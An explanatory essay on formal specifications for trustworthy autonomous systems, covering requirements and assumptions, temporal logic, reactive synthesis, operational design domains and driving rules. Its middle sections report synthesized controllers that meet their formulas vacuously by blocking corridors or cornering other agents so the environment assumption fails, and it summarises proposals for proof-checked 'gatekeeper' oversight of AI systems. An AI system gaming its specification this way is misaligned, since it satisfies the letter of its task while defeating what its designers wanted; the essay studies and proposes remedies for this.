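# Formal specifications for trustworthy autonomous systems in uncertain environments

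## What a specification is and how it is used to show trustworthiness

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, hospital robots and some software agents. A specification is a precise statement of what such a system must and must not do. Engineers either build the system from it or check the finished system against it. A formal specification is written in a language with a mathematical meaning, usually a logic, so whether a behavior complies has a definite answer, which a computer can often find.

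A specification is used to help show that people are right to rely on a system. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system, which can change and can be mistaken. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system, and of how people build and run it, that justify relying on it. People may distrust a hospital robot with excellent brakes because it startles them, and trust a charming one with bad brakes. There is no settled list of the properties that make a system trustworthy, and *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that the literature has no unified definition. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of verification and robotics researchers, adopts four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

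### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

The clearest account of what a specification has to accomplish comes from work on ordinary software in the 1990s. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave wanted to use formal methods on requirements, and Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood what a requirement was. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, starts by separating the machine, by which he means a computer with its program, from the environment, the part of the world that the machine will affect. A requirement (R) is a condition that people want to be true in the environment, and it need not mention the machine at all: someone presses a button and the lift comes. An environment assumption (E) is a condition that holds there whatever the machine does. Jackson's own term is "environment assertion". The specification (S) covers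 only the strip where machine and environment touch, which means the signals that the machine receives and the commands that it gives. The three must stand in this relation:

E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S, with no further knowledge of the world. In Jackson's lift example, a sensor at each floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. From these facts and the rule "switch the motor off when the sensor comes on", it follows that a rising car stops 0.25 inch below the floor, even though the software never measures the car's position.

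Now take a robot that carries medicine along a hospital corridor, with invented figures.

- **Requirement:** the robot never injures anyone.
- **Environment assumptions:** people in the corridor move at no more than 1.5 meters per second. The scanner detects every person within 1.6 meters. Scanner and brakes together need 0.1 seconds to respond. The robot's top speed is 1 meter per second, and its brakes take off at least 2 meters per second in each second. Nobody comes to harm by walking into a robot that has stopped.
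- **Specification:** whenever the scanner detects something within 1.6 meters, command the brakes within 0.1 seconds, and do not release them until the scanner is clear.

Suppose the robot is at top speed when a person walking straight toward it crosses the 1.6-meter line. The robot travels 0.2 meters before the brakes act and another 0.25 meters while braking (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), and stops after 0.7 seconds. The person walks 1.05 meters in that time. Together they close 1.5 meters of the 1.6-meter gap, so the robot stops before any contact, and the last assumption rules out injury.

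However, the argument also assumed that the person crossed the line, which is not on the list. Someone who steps out of a doorway half a meter ahead of the robot never crosses it. The engineer must either add the assumption that no doors open onto the route or strengthen the specification so that the robot creeps past doorways. The argument also fails, for a different reason, with a child running at 3 meters per second. The child covers 2.1 meters in those 0.7 seconds, and the robot may still be moving when they meet, even though its software has done exactly what the specification requires.

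This is why engineers distinguish verification, checking that the system meets its specification, from validation, checking that the specification captures what people want. Validation has to deal with words as well as numbers. "Person" and "injure" each need what Jackson calls a designation, an informal rule for recognizing when a term applies. He concedes that no such rule is perfect, because the physical world is not formal. Jackson illustrates the harm a missing designation can do with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator tracked the electric current in the magnet that worked the valve, not the valve itself.

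Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, make the same point about cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Researchers prove a guarantee about a model, and it carries over to the deployed machine only where the assumptions hold. From 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, they extracted 423 assumptions and labeled them by type. Of the labels, 53.8 percent concerned the model itself (how it simplifies the system, how faithful it is) and only 8.5 percent concerned sensing and perception. Human behavior accounted for less than 6 percent, but the survey left out research on human interaction, which limits what that figure shows. The small share for sensing is harder to explain, since every line of the corridor robot's safety derivation depends on its scanner.

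### Asking whether a model satisfies a formula

To check a specification by machine, engineers need a model, M, and a formula, φ. For the corridor robot, M might be a set of states and the possible moves between them. Each state would record which stretch of corridor the robot is in, whether it is carrying a parcel, whether a person is near, and what speed the software has commanded. A run is an endless path through these states. Verification checks whether M satisfies φ, written M ⊨ φ, which requires φ to be true of every run.

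Most formulas express safety or liveness. Farrell and colleagues describe safety as "something bad never happens" and liveness as "something good will eventually happen". Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, illustrate both with an aircraft's control system, which must never be in take-off mode and landing mode at once (safety) and must eventually reach cruising altitude (liveness). A recording that shows the system in both modes at once refutes the safety property, but no finite recording can refute the liveness property, because the aircraft might still reach cruising altitude after the recording ends. A specification needs both kinds of property, because a delivery robot that never leaves its charger would meet a requirement not to injure anyone without making any deliveries.

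Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common language for such formulas. It combines simple statements that are true or false at each step using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time.

| Operator | Symbol | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| next p | ○p | p is true at the following step |
| always p | □p | p is true now and at every later step |
| eventually p | ◇p | p is true now or at some later step |
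| p until q | p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |

Let *near* be true when the scanner detects a person within 3 meters, and *slow* when the commanded speed is at most 0.3 meters per second. The rule for slowing near people is then

□(near → ○slow)

The formula means that at every step, if a person is near, the robot is commanded to go slowly at the next step. Without the small circle, which stands for "at the next step", the robot would have to be slow at the same step a person appears, before its software could react. If people may appear at any time, only a robot that always moves slowly could comply.

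For delivering again and again the formula is

□◇delivered

The formula □◇delivered means that at every point in the run, there is a delivery still to come. ◇delivered alone is too weak, because a robot could satisfy it by making one delivery and then stopping permanently. But □◇delivered is too strong on its own, because a person could make it impossible to satisfy by leaving a bed across the corridor forever. The usual fix is to include the environment assumption in the formula. □◇clear → □◇delivered requires the robot to keep making deliveries only if the way keeps becoming clear. Farrell and colleagues describe this assumption/guarantee form as the pattern that many specifications follow. However, plain LTL doesn't measure elapsed time or how well a requirement is met, so a robot that delivers once a century still satisfies □◇delivered.

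### Four ways of using a specification

Kress-Gazit and colleagues divide the techniques for gaining confidence in a system into four types and rank them by how much of the system's possible behavior each one covers.

Synthesis generates a controller from the specification alone, including its assumptions. The controller satisfies the specification, so the design needs no separate proof. However, synthesis can fail if the engineer forgets to state an assumption. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. With no assumptions about walls, the synthesis program allows for walls that move and hit the robot, so it reports that no controller exists. Adding the assumption that walls don't move changes the result.

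Design-time verification checks a model of an existing design against a specification. A model checker explores the model's reachable states, while a theorem prover derives the specified property from axioms. If verification succeeds, every behavior of the model satisfies the specification. If it fails, it usually produces a counterexample, a run that violates the specification, which engineers use to repair the design or, quite often, the specification itself.

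Runtime monitoring checks data from the working system against the specification. A monitor judges only the current run, but it may detect a problem early enough to stop the robot or switch it to a safe mode. Testing, the least exhaustive of the four methods, runs the real system or a detailed simulation in a set of situations and uses the specification to decide whether it passes. Testing finds failures, and engineers can measure how varied the tests were, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that the system will meet the specification in untested situations.

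More exhaustive methods need less realistic models, because each added detail multiplies the number of states. If the corridor is divided into 100 cells and the robot has three speeds and can be loaded or empty, there are 600 states. Adding one pedestrian, who may stand in any cell, brings the number to 60,000, and three pedestrians bring it to 600 million. That count still leaves out friction, scanner noise and the direction in which anyone is looking. An exhaustive method has to account for every state, so engineers simplify the model until the computation finishes. Synthesis needs the simplest model, because it searches among possible controllers as well as possible runs. A test follows one run at a time, so it doesn't need this simplification, and a test on the real robot includes real friction and noise. However, tests cover only a few of the possible runs, while a proof covers every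 run in the simplified corridor.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that no single technique is enough, and the case studies that Farrell and colleagues collected support this conclusion. In one, engineers formalized 20 requirements for a spacecraft arm that catches debris in orbit, used static proof and runtime monitors, and then tested the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors caught faults that the engineers had planted. The testbed also exposed requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation but that the hardware could not meet. In a second case, a robot handed table legs to a person and had to check the person's gaze, hand position and grip before letting go. Researchers combined formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements of the others. It is still an open question how to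 combine such different kinds of results. Farrell and colleagues ask whether a proof about one component and a test of another concern the same property, and how the two could support a single assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Kinds of uncertainty about the environment

All four techniques inherit the environment assumptions, and those can fail for different reasons, which need different repairs.

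The engineering literature distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance of the facts. The number of visitors in the corridor at noon varies by chance, and more study will yield a probability but will not remove the variation. Whether porters push linen carts through on Sundays is a fact the engineer doesn't know but could learn by watching for a few Sundays. The same source of uncertainty can be either kind, depending on how well it has been studied. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) classes weather and traffic as aleatoric where they simply vary, and as epistemic where engineers have modeled them badly or tested too little. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) singles out epistemic uncertainty as a particular obstacle to verification. Engineers cannot assign a probability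 to an event they have not thought of, such as a cart appearing in the corridor.

Some sensor error, such as random noise in a scanner, is chance variation. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (2025) classes other errors, such as a camera mistaking one object for another, as partly reducible ignorance, because better training data would make them rarer. Either kind can make a formula hold when it should not. If the scanner misses a person, *near* is false, so the rule about slowing down holds even though the robot drives on at full speed.

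The classification becomes contentious when it covers the behavior of other agents. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) counts both a brake failure and a pedestrian's sudden appearance in the lane as chance variation, which lets engineers estimate a rate for each. But people, unlike brakes, watch the car and adjust. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that people grow less cautious around a machine as they get used to it, cutting corners and giving it less room. A rate measured in a robot's first month may therefore be wrong by its sixth.

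Any assumption can become false over time, even if it was true when the proof was done. For example, hospitals move wards and lay new floors. Farrell and colleagues warn that such changes can invalidate finished verification work by taking the system outside the conditions the work assumed. They add that laws and public attitudes also change, and then the requirement goes out of date.

### The 2021 workshop and its roadmap

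Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote their paper to survey these problems. It came out of a September 2021 workshop called "Specifying for Trustworthiness", part of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems program of UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder. The co-authors include psychologists and a sociologist as well as computer scientists and engineers.

The obstacles to writing a specification differ with the number of autonomous agents and whether people work with them. Britain's Highway Code says that after overtaking, drivers should move back to the left as soon as possible but "not cut in". Learners pick up what this means from an instructor, but no one has put it into a form that a car's software could use. The Code also warns drivers not to pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down, which depends on what the other driver does. In a swarm of small robots, engineers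 can specify each robot in the ordinary way, but the behavior that matters emerges from all of them together. In medical imaging, experts have never fully written down what they look for, so the specification may simply be that the system should agree with the radiologist.

The paper draws ten challenges from these cases. Four concern people: how to specify human behavior in joint work, how to model a user whose abilities change, how to treat security as a social matter, and what counts as an explanation and for whom. Two concern changes to the standards for systems whose functions evolve and to the specifications themselves. The remaining four concern the practice of specification: making systems checkable, coping with incomplete specifications, establishing the real intent behind a rule, and balancing conflicting demands. For example, a car in a crowded market square is safest if it waits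 until the way is completely clear, but then it may never get across.

The paper is an agenda agreed among people who work on the subject, and it does not measure how often any of these problems causes harm. It also deliberately leaves formalization until there is a more mature understanding of what trustworthiness requires. That order is defensible, but it means a reader cannot tell whether each of the ten problems is hard because nobody has yet written the formula or because no formula would be adequate. In 2026 Farrell and colleagues still listed defining properties among the open problems for systems that learn, with "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate" as an example.

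That example illustrates a difficulty with R, the requirements. Whether people rely on a robot depends on whether it is safe, whether it seems safe to them, and whether it follows local social norms. Kress-Gazit and colleagues observe that the usual safety and liveness formulas do not capture perceived safety or social norms. The other difficulty is with E, the description of the environment. Every proof depends on this description, but corridors, streets and the people in them cannot be fully described before the robot starts work.

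## The case for writing the specification first and proving the system against it

In top-down specification, engineers write the requirements for the whole system first and derive the design and the checks from them. For a hospital robot, they can write down early what they want it to do and what they assume about the corridors it will work in. Supporters of this approach accept that the description of the corridors will be incomplete. They argue that every design relies on assumptions, and that people can examine the ones that are written down.

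### What an early specification buys

One argument for writing the specification first is that faults cost less to fix early in design. *Specification* (Rozier, 2016) reports estimates, credited to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, that about 70 percent of faults enter a project during the early design phases, but engineers find 96.5 percent of faults in the later stages of integration and testing. Removing a fault at final acceptance or in operation costs an estimated 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it in early design.

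The multiple comes from two conference talks, so it is a rough guide. It also describes how much late discovery costs, not how many of those faults a formal specification would have caught, though a specification could clearly catch some faults of that kind. The missing assumption about doorways in the corridor robot's safety argument was found on paper, before anyone had bought a scanner.

Rozier gives two examples of early analysis at NASA. In the first, researchers studied an automated air traffic control system while there were still thousands of ways to allocate its essential functions. To find the safest designs before any were built, they checked 1,620 pairs of model and specification at about five minutes a pair, or roughly 135 hours of computing. Preparing the models and formulas took more than 1,000 person-hours. The second example is LADEE, a mission to study the Moon's thin atmosphere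 and dust. Its engineers started from specified requirements, refined them by analysis against models, and generated software automatically from the verified models. Rozier calls the mission a resounding success, but the team also used inspections, static analysis and code coverage, so the success can't be credited to the specification alone. Rozier adds that some design processes at NASA don't formally define requirements until the testing phase, when it is too late to use them in the design.

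Writing a formula also forces people to settle what their words mean. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes researchers who formalized German rules on overtaking, including one under which "no following road user shall be endangered". To formalize that rule, the researchers had to define "endangered" precisely. A lawyer or another engineer can now read their definition and object if it is a bad one. Kress-Gazit and colleagues similarly argue that a formal model of people and robots working together is useful partly because its makers have to state what they assume about each, which exposes the limits of the guarantee.

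### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis takes the top-down approach furthest, because a program derives the controller directly from the specification. The program treats the task as a game between the environment and the system. At each step, the environment sets the inputs, such as what the scanner detects and which doors are open, and the system then chooses the outputs, such as the robot's next move. The environment can produce any sequence of events that the assumptions permit, including the least favorable ones. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that satisfies it for every such sequence. The program writes out that strategy as a finite-state machine, which serves as the controller.

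The warehouse robot that must never hit a wall shows how much depends on what the assumptions permit. Divide the floor into square cells. At each step the robot may stay where it is or move to one of four neighboring cells. Let *hit* be true when the robot is in a cell that contains a wall. The requirement is

□¬hit

where ¬ means "not". With no assumption about walls, the environment player may put a wall in any cell at any step. It can therefore put walls in the robot's own cell and in all four neighboring cells at once. Every move open to the robot now ends in a wall, so no controller can meet the requirement and the specification is unrealizable. The repair is to add an assumption for each cell c:

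□(wall_c ↔ ○wall_c)

The double arrow means "if and only if", so a cell that contains a wall now will contain one at the next step, and an empty cell will stay empty. A robot that starts in an empty cell can then always move to another empty cell or stay put, so the specification becomes realizable. Few engineers would think to write down that walls stay still, but synthesis requires them to, which is an advantage over a design process in which the assumption stays unstated.

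The robot also needs goals, such as making deliveries. Much of the work on robots uses a restricted part of LTL called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Its central formula is

□◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Aₘ → □◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and". If each of the environment conditions A₁ to Aₘ holds infinitely often, then the system must reach each of the goals G₁ to Gₙ infinitely often. A full GR(1) specification also has conditions on the start and on every step. For the corridor robot, it might look like this:

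| | Assumptions about the environment | Guarantees by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | No person is near | The robot is at its charger |
| At every step | Walls stay where they are | If a person is near, the robot is slow at the next step |
| Infinitely often | The corridor is clear | The robot makes a delivery |

The program solves the game by working backward from the goals. It first assumes that the system player might win from every state. For each goal, it collects the states from which the robot can reach that goal at the next step whatever the environment does, then the states from which the robot can force a move into that collection, and so on. It also collects the states from which the robot can keep one of the environment conditions false forever, because such a run also satisfies the formula. *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level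 Tasks* (2022) explains that the system can win either by achieving its guarantee or by falsifying the assumption. The program discards the states that end up in no collection and repeats the process until there are none left to discard. If the starting state remains, the specification is realizable.

GR(1) is attractive because synthesis from it takes much less time than synthesis from full LTL can. Synthesis from full LTL takes time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. Synthesis from GR(1) takes time that is singly exponential in the number of true-or-false variables, or roughly the square of the number of states. To illustrate the difference, 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰ has 309 digits. *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) gives an example in which a robot and a moving obstacle share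 a grid of 15 by 8 cells. Seven variables encode the position of each, so the 14 variables have 16,384 combinations. The square of that is about 268 million, which an ordinary computer can handle.

In return, engineers have to fit their whole specification into the GR(1) structure. According to *Spectra* (2019), a paper on a specification language for synthesis, GR(1) still covers most of the well-known LTL patterns. The growth in the number of states is a harder limit.

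### Complying by blocking the corridor

The corridor robot's main rule has the GR(1) form:

□◇clear → □◇delivered

The assumption was meant to excuse the robot if somebody left a bed across the corridor forever. Suppose a porter is about to wheel the bed away, and the only way out is past the robot. If the robot stays parked in the gap, the bed can't leave and the corridor is never clear again. □◇clear is then false, which makes the whole formula true, so the robot has met its specification without making any deliveries. The formula doesn't distinguish between a corridor that stays blocked because the porter forgot the bed and one that stays blocked because of the robot.

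Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues set out the four possible outcomes in a table. "Assumption implies guarantee" is violated only when the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. The other three outcomes are equally acceptable under it, so a run in which both the assumption and the guarantee fail counts as just as good as one in which both hold.

Synthesis programs do produce such controllers. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, put two robots in a maze of six cells. The controlled robot had to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumed that the other robot would keep visiting the lower left and upper right corners, so it could not block the middle forever. An obvious solution is for the two to take turns passing through the middle. But slugs, a widely available synthesis tool, returned a controller that waits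 for the other robot to move up, drives into the lower left corner, and stays there forever. The other robot can then never complete its rounds, so the assumption fails and the controller is formally correct. In the grid example from Ehlers and colleagues, the robot similarly took detours to corner the moving obstacle unless it was already very close to its goal.

Adding an assumption to repair an unrealizable specification can let a controller satisfy it without doing the intended task. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a home with a cat. The specification is unrealizable because the cat may stay in a dirty room forever. Adding the assumption that the cat leaves makes a controller possible, but that controller can end the run at its first move, before the cat has had time to leave.

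An engineer who notices the trick can rewrite the assumption. For example, the assumption that a door keeps opening could exclude times when the robot is standing against it. Ehlers and colleagues object that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, and that finding them by hand would defeat the purpose of automatic synthesis. I think this objection is right, but it applies only to assumptions that the robot can affect. A warehouse robot can't move the walls, so it can't exploit the assumption that they stay where they are.

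### When an assumption fails

The assumption that walls stay where they are can still turn out to be false, because hospitals and warehouses move partitions. The formula then gives no protection, since an implication is true whenever its left side is false. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, illustrate this with an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection on a chip. The arbiter must eventually grant each request, must never grant both devices access at once, and must grant nothing while the connection is locked. No controller can satisfy all of these guarantees without an assumption about locking, and the original specification assumes that the connection is never locked. If it is locked even once, the controller no longer has to satisfy any of the guarantees, including the ban on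 granting both devices access at once.

The usual definition of GR(1) softens this a little by forbidding a controller to break an every-step guarantee before the environment has broken an every-step assumption. The robot that blocks the corridor must still slow down for people, because the assumption that failed was only about what happens infinitely often. But once somebody moves a partition, an every-step assumption has failed, and from then on this rule also lapses, although it has nothing to do with partitions.

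A controller may still behave sensibly at that point, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it to. This matters most where the assumptions concern people. In driving, Abeywickrama and colleagues argue, the safety of the whole system is in question if another driver violates any assumption about how drivers will behave.

### Keeping the assumptions possible

Researchers have addressed the blocking problem by changing what counts as a solution. Ehlers and colleagues require a cooperative controller, in which every reachable state has some continuation where both the assumptions and the guarantees hold. Such a robot may corner the obstacle temporarily but must eventually release it. Majumdar and colleagues require the controller to always leave the environment able to satisfy its infinitely-often assumptions. In their maze, this rules out parking in the other robot's corner, and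 their program finds the solution in which the robots take turns. Neither method raises the order of the computing time, and Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm still takes time proportional to the square of the number of states.

This handles blocking well because it removes the fault without requiring engineers to list every way of exploiting an assumption. But it relies on the environment to use the opportunity. If a porter could move the bed but never does, the robot still has no delivery to make.

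Engineers can also test the assumptions before synthesis by replacing the robot's goals with an impossible one and running the same game. The system player can then win only by making an assumption fail. If it can do this from even one state that the game might reach, the specification can be exploited. Specifications that pass the test are called well-separated.

Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, built this test into a program that generates supervisors for robots. A supervisor chooses which action to attempt next, such as planning a path or grasping an object, and responds when the action succeeds or fails. They compared ways of writing the specification in six settings across four domains: a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery task and a quadcopter. One formulation assumed fair outcomes when the robot retries an action and included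 a memory of unfinished actions. It could produce controllers that were formally correct but entered a cycle from which the robot could never reach its goal. Only one formulation yielded a usable controller in all six settings under both ways of encoding the actions.

Their remedy is to audit each controller after synthesis for deadlocks and for traps from which the goal is unreachable, and to build only those that pass. The team then flew a real quadcopter under controllers that had passed. The comparison used a single synthesis tool and a limited computing budget, so another tool might favor another formulation. But the need for an audit weakens one of the selling points of synthesis, that a controller derived from its specification needs no further checking. The controller is certain to satisfy the formula, but the formula may permit a robot that never finishes its task.

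### Surviving a broken assumption

When assumptions fail temporarily, the damage should be temporary too. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, extended a synthesis tool so that a finite number of violations of the every-step assumptions causes only a finite number of violations of the every-step guarantees. *Synthesizing robust systems* (2014) adds the requirements that the system return to normal with as few errors as possible and, if an infinitely-often assumption fails, still fulfill as many guarantees as it can. Engineers can also write the tolerance into the assumption itself, for example by assuming at most two scanner failures in any ten steps. The controller must then meet its guarantees despite two failures, but it no longer has to if a third occurs within those ten steps.

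A guarantee that a system will break a rule only finitely many times can be weak. A robot that hits three people after a scanner fault and none afterward satisfies it. A bound on the number of violations is more useful, but for a rule about injuring people the only acceptable bound may be zero. No controller can guarantee zero violations if the rule was achievable only under the assumption that failed.

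In *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2016), Tabuada and Neider changed the logic instead. In ordinary LTL, □p is either true or false, so a single lapse counts the same as permanent failure. In their version, it has five grades: p holds always, always from some point on, infinitely often, at least once, or never. An implication is fully true only if the guarantee reaches at least the same grade as the assumption. If the scanner fails once and then works for good, the robot must also behave correctly from some point on. A robot that misbehaves forever after that one failure violates the specification, although ordinary LTL would have accepted it.

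Two methods from 2026 deal with assumptions that stay wrong for longer. Georgescu and colleagues revise the specification. Their program takes a recording of the violation, searches for weaker assumptions consistent with it, and weakens the guarantees only where no controller could exist otherwise. For the arbiter, an earlier repair method had deleted both the assumption about locking and the rule against granting access during a lock. The new method can replace "the connection is never locked" with "the connection is unlocked infinitely often", which keeps every guarantee because the arbiter can wait for the lock to open. Across five case studies, the method found revisions that preserved all the original guarantees. However, these are standard examples from the literature, and a weaker assumption that fits one recorded violation may not fit the next.

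Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, keep the specification unchanged and prepare for its assumptions to fail in different combinations. Their example is a vacuum robot that must keep visiting every room, on the assumption that every door keeps opening. Under the standard formula, the robot would not have to clean anything if one door stayed closed permanently. Their program computes a separate strategy for each set of doors that might keep opening, each designed to reach as many rooms as possible without blocking a door. While the robot works, monitors estimate which doors are still opening, and the robot picks among the strategies with probabilities based on those estimates. They prove that the robot eventually settles on the best strategy for the doors that keep opening. In their benchmarks, this took a few hundred steps.

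One drawback is that the number of strategies doubles with each assumption, so ten doors require 1,024 strategies. Another is that the proof requires two conditions to hold. Apart from blocking doors, the robot's actions must not affect which ones keep opening, and the waits between openings must have an upper limit. These conditions are reasonable for automatic doors but much less so for doors that people operate, because people may start closing a door if the robot annoys them.

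### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious version of the top-down approach applies it to advanced AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with three things: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The parts correspond closely to Jackson's scheme, with the world model as the environment assumptions and the safety specification as the requirement. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as an upper bound on the chance of a given harm.

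A proof is appealing because it could cover situations that a very capable system creates and nobody thought to test, as long as the model includes them. Critics focus on the model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, and that for the threats people worry about most, such as those involving human biology, nobody can build a sufficiently accurate model or collect the data to run it. Supporters can reply that a world model only has to include everything that might happen, which a cautious model can do by leaving many possibilities open. It doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen.

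The warehouse robot example shows a drawback of this reply. If the model allows for moving walls, no controller is safe under it. Getting a proof requires ruling out possibilities, and each exclusion is an assumption that may be false. The synthesis results of 2026 concern doors, a circuit and a quadcopter, and even at that size researchers are still finding controllers that satisfy the formula but never reach the goal. These results give little support for the claim that the method will extend to a model containing people and institutions.

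Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put the idea into practice with Safeguarded AI, a program that it announced with £59 million in funding. The program aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do. Its intended uses include balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have good mathematical models and can say fairly exactly which outcomes are unacceptable.

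## The case for limiting the environment in which the specification must hold

Streets are harder to describe accurately than an electricity grid, but makers of automated vehicles can choose where their vehicles drive. They argue that nobody can specify correct behavior for every road, season and crowd, so a maker should declare the conditions of use and prove or test the vehicle's behavior within them. In terms of Jackson's relation E, S ⊢ R, the maker picks a part of the world where the assumptions E are short enough to write down and check. A hospital could likewise keep the corridor robot to a corridor without doorways.

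Declaring the operating conditions also makes testing more manageable. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, explain that this excludes a long tail of increasingly unlikely situations, which could otherwise require something like a billion miles of driving. But excluding these situations is acceptable only if they are unlikely enough to pose no unreasonable risk, so the choice of conditions needs its own evidence.

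### What a declared domain contains

Engineers call the declared conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, defines it as the conditions in which a system "is specifically designed to function" (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). The ODD includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

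Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* that a Level 4 system drives itself without human help, but its domain may be limited to one district or to certain weather. A Level 5 system must cope with any road conditions that a human driver could manage, so its maker can't exclude the difficult ones.

The international standard ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy, a structured list of attributes for the maker to fill in. Its top-level categories are scenery (such as zones, lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (such as wind, rain and fog) and dynamic elements (such as other vehicles and pedestrians). OpenODD, a format from the industry association ASAM, uses nearly the same three categories and stores the result in a form that both people and programs can read. Here is a small domain for an invented delivery vehicle:

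| Category | Declared conditions |
|---|---|
| Scenery | One mapped city district; paved streets with speed limits up to 30 km/h |
| Environment | Daylight; temperature above 3 °C; dry weather or rain up to 2 mm per hour |
| Dynamic objects | Cars, vans, bicycles and pedestrians |

If the maker of a system didn't specify a condition, such as fog, OpenODD has two modes for handling it. Restrictive mode treats the condition as outside the domain, and permissive mode treats it as inside.

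| Condition | Restrictive mode | Permissive mode |
|---|---|---|
| Rain at 1 mm per hour | Inside | Inside |
| Rain at 5 mm per hour | Outside | Outside |
| Fog | Outside | Inside |
| A horse and rider | Outside | Inside |

Omitting a condition therefore has different consequences in the two modes. In restrictive mode, the vehicle stays in the depot on a foggy day when it might have driven safely. In permissive mode, it drives, and its maker has promised safe behavior in fog without necessarily having tested it. Reactive synthesis is permissive in the same way, but a synthesis program can at least report that no controller exists, whereas the maker gets no warning when an entry is missing from a list of permitted conditions.

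Restrictive mode is the safer default, but taken literally it would exclude almost every street, because streets contain things that no list mentions, such as wet leaves or a balloon tied to a gate. OpenODD lets engineers set the mode for each attribute, so the delivery vehicle could be restrictive about weather and permissive about roadside objects. To do this well, engineers must know which kinds of unlisted things might be dangerous, which is a smaller version of the problem the domain was supposed to solve.

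### Leaving the domain

A domain also needs a rule for what the vehicle must do at its border. If the specification were only □inside → □safe, a minute of fog would make □inside false, and the vehicle would never again be required to be safe, as happened to the arbiter after one locked connection. ISO 34503 avoids this by adding a requirement. According to Brettin and colleagues, a vehicle that reaches the border of its domain must either hand over to a person who is ready to drive or begin a minimal risk maneuver, which aims to bring it to a stable stop with less risk of a crash. The vehicle must first detect the border, which is a task for runtime monitors.

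But the maneuver may take place outside the domain. If fog closes in quickly, the delivery vehicle has to rely on sensors that its maker never tested in fog to find somewhere to stop. Brettin and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an automated vehicle reaches a construction site outside its domain and calls a remote operator, who starts to steer it through. When the radio link fails, the operator can't control the vehicle, and the automated system is already in conditions it can't handle. Simply braking in a straight line could also be unsafe, as several of the same researchers concluded from earlier simulations of an urban road with another vehicle following behind.

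Researchers have proposed limiting remote driving to places where a dedicated onboard system can carry out the minimal risk maneuver without the remote connection. The vehicle then has one domain for normal driving and a larger one for stopping safely. This is sensible because stopping is easier than driving, so engineers can specify it for more conditions. However, the researchers demonstrate the approach only through a worked use case.

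### Bounding other drivers instead of predicting them

A domain can list vans and bicycles, but the safety of the delivery vehicle also depends on what their drivers and riders do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the Intel company Mobileye, assumes limits on their behavior. For example, it assumes a limit on how hard the driver in front can brake. The car keeps far enough back to stop safely if that driver brakes that hard, so it doesn't need to predict whether the driver will brake.

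Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned to rules because they thought testing alone could not establish safety. They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours and argued that society would demand one per billion hours from machines. Demonstrating that rate would take at least a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and engineers would have to repeat the testing after any change to the planning software.

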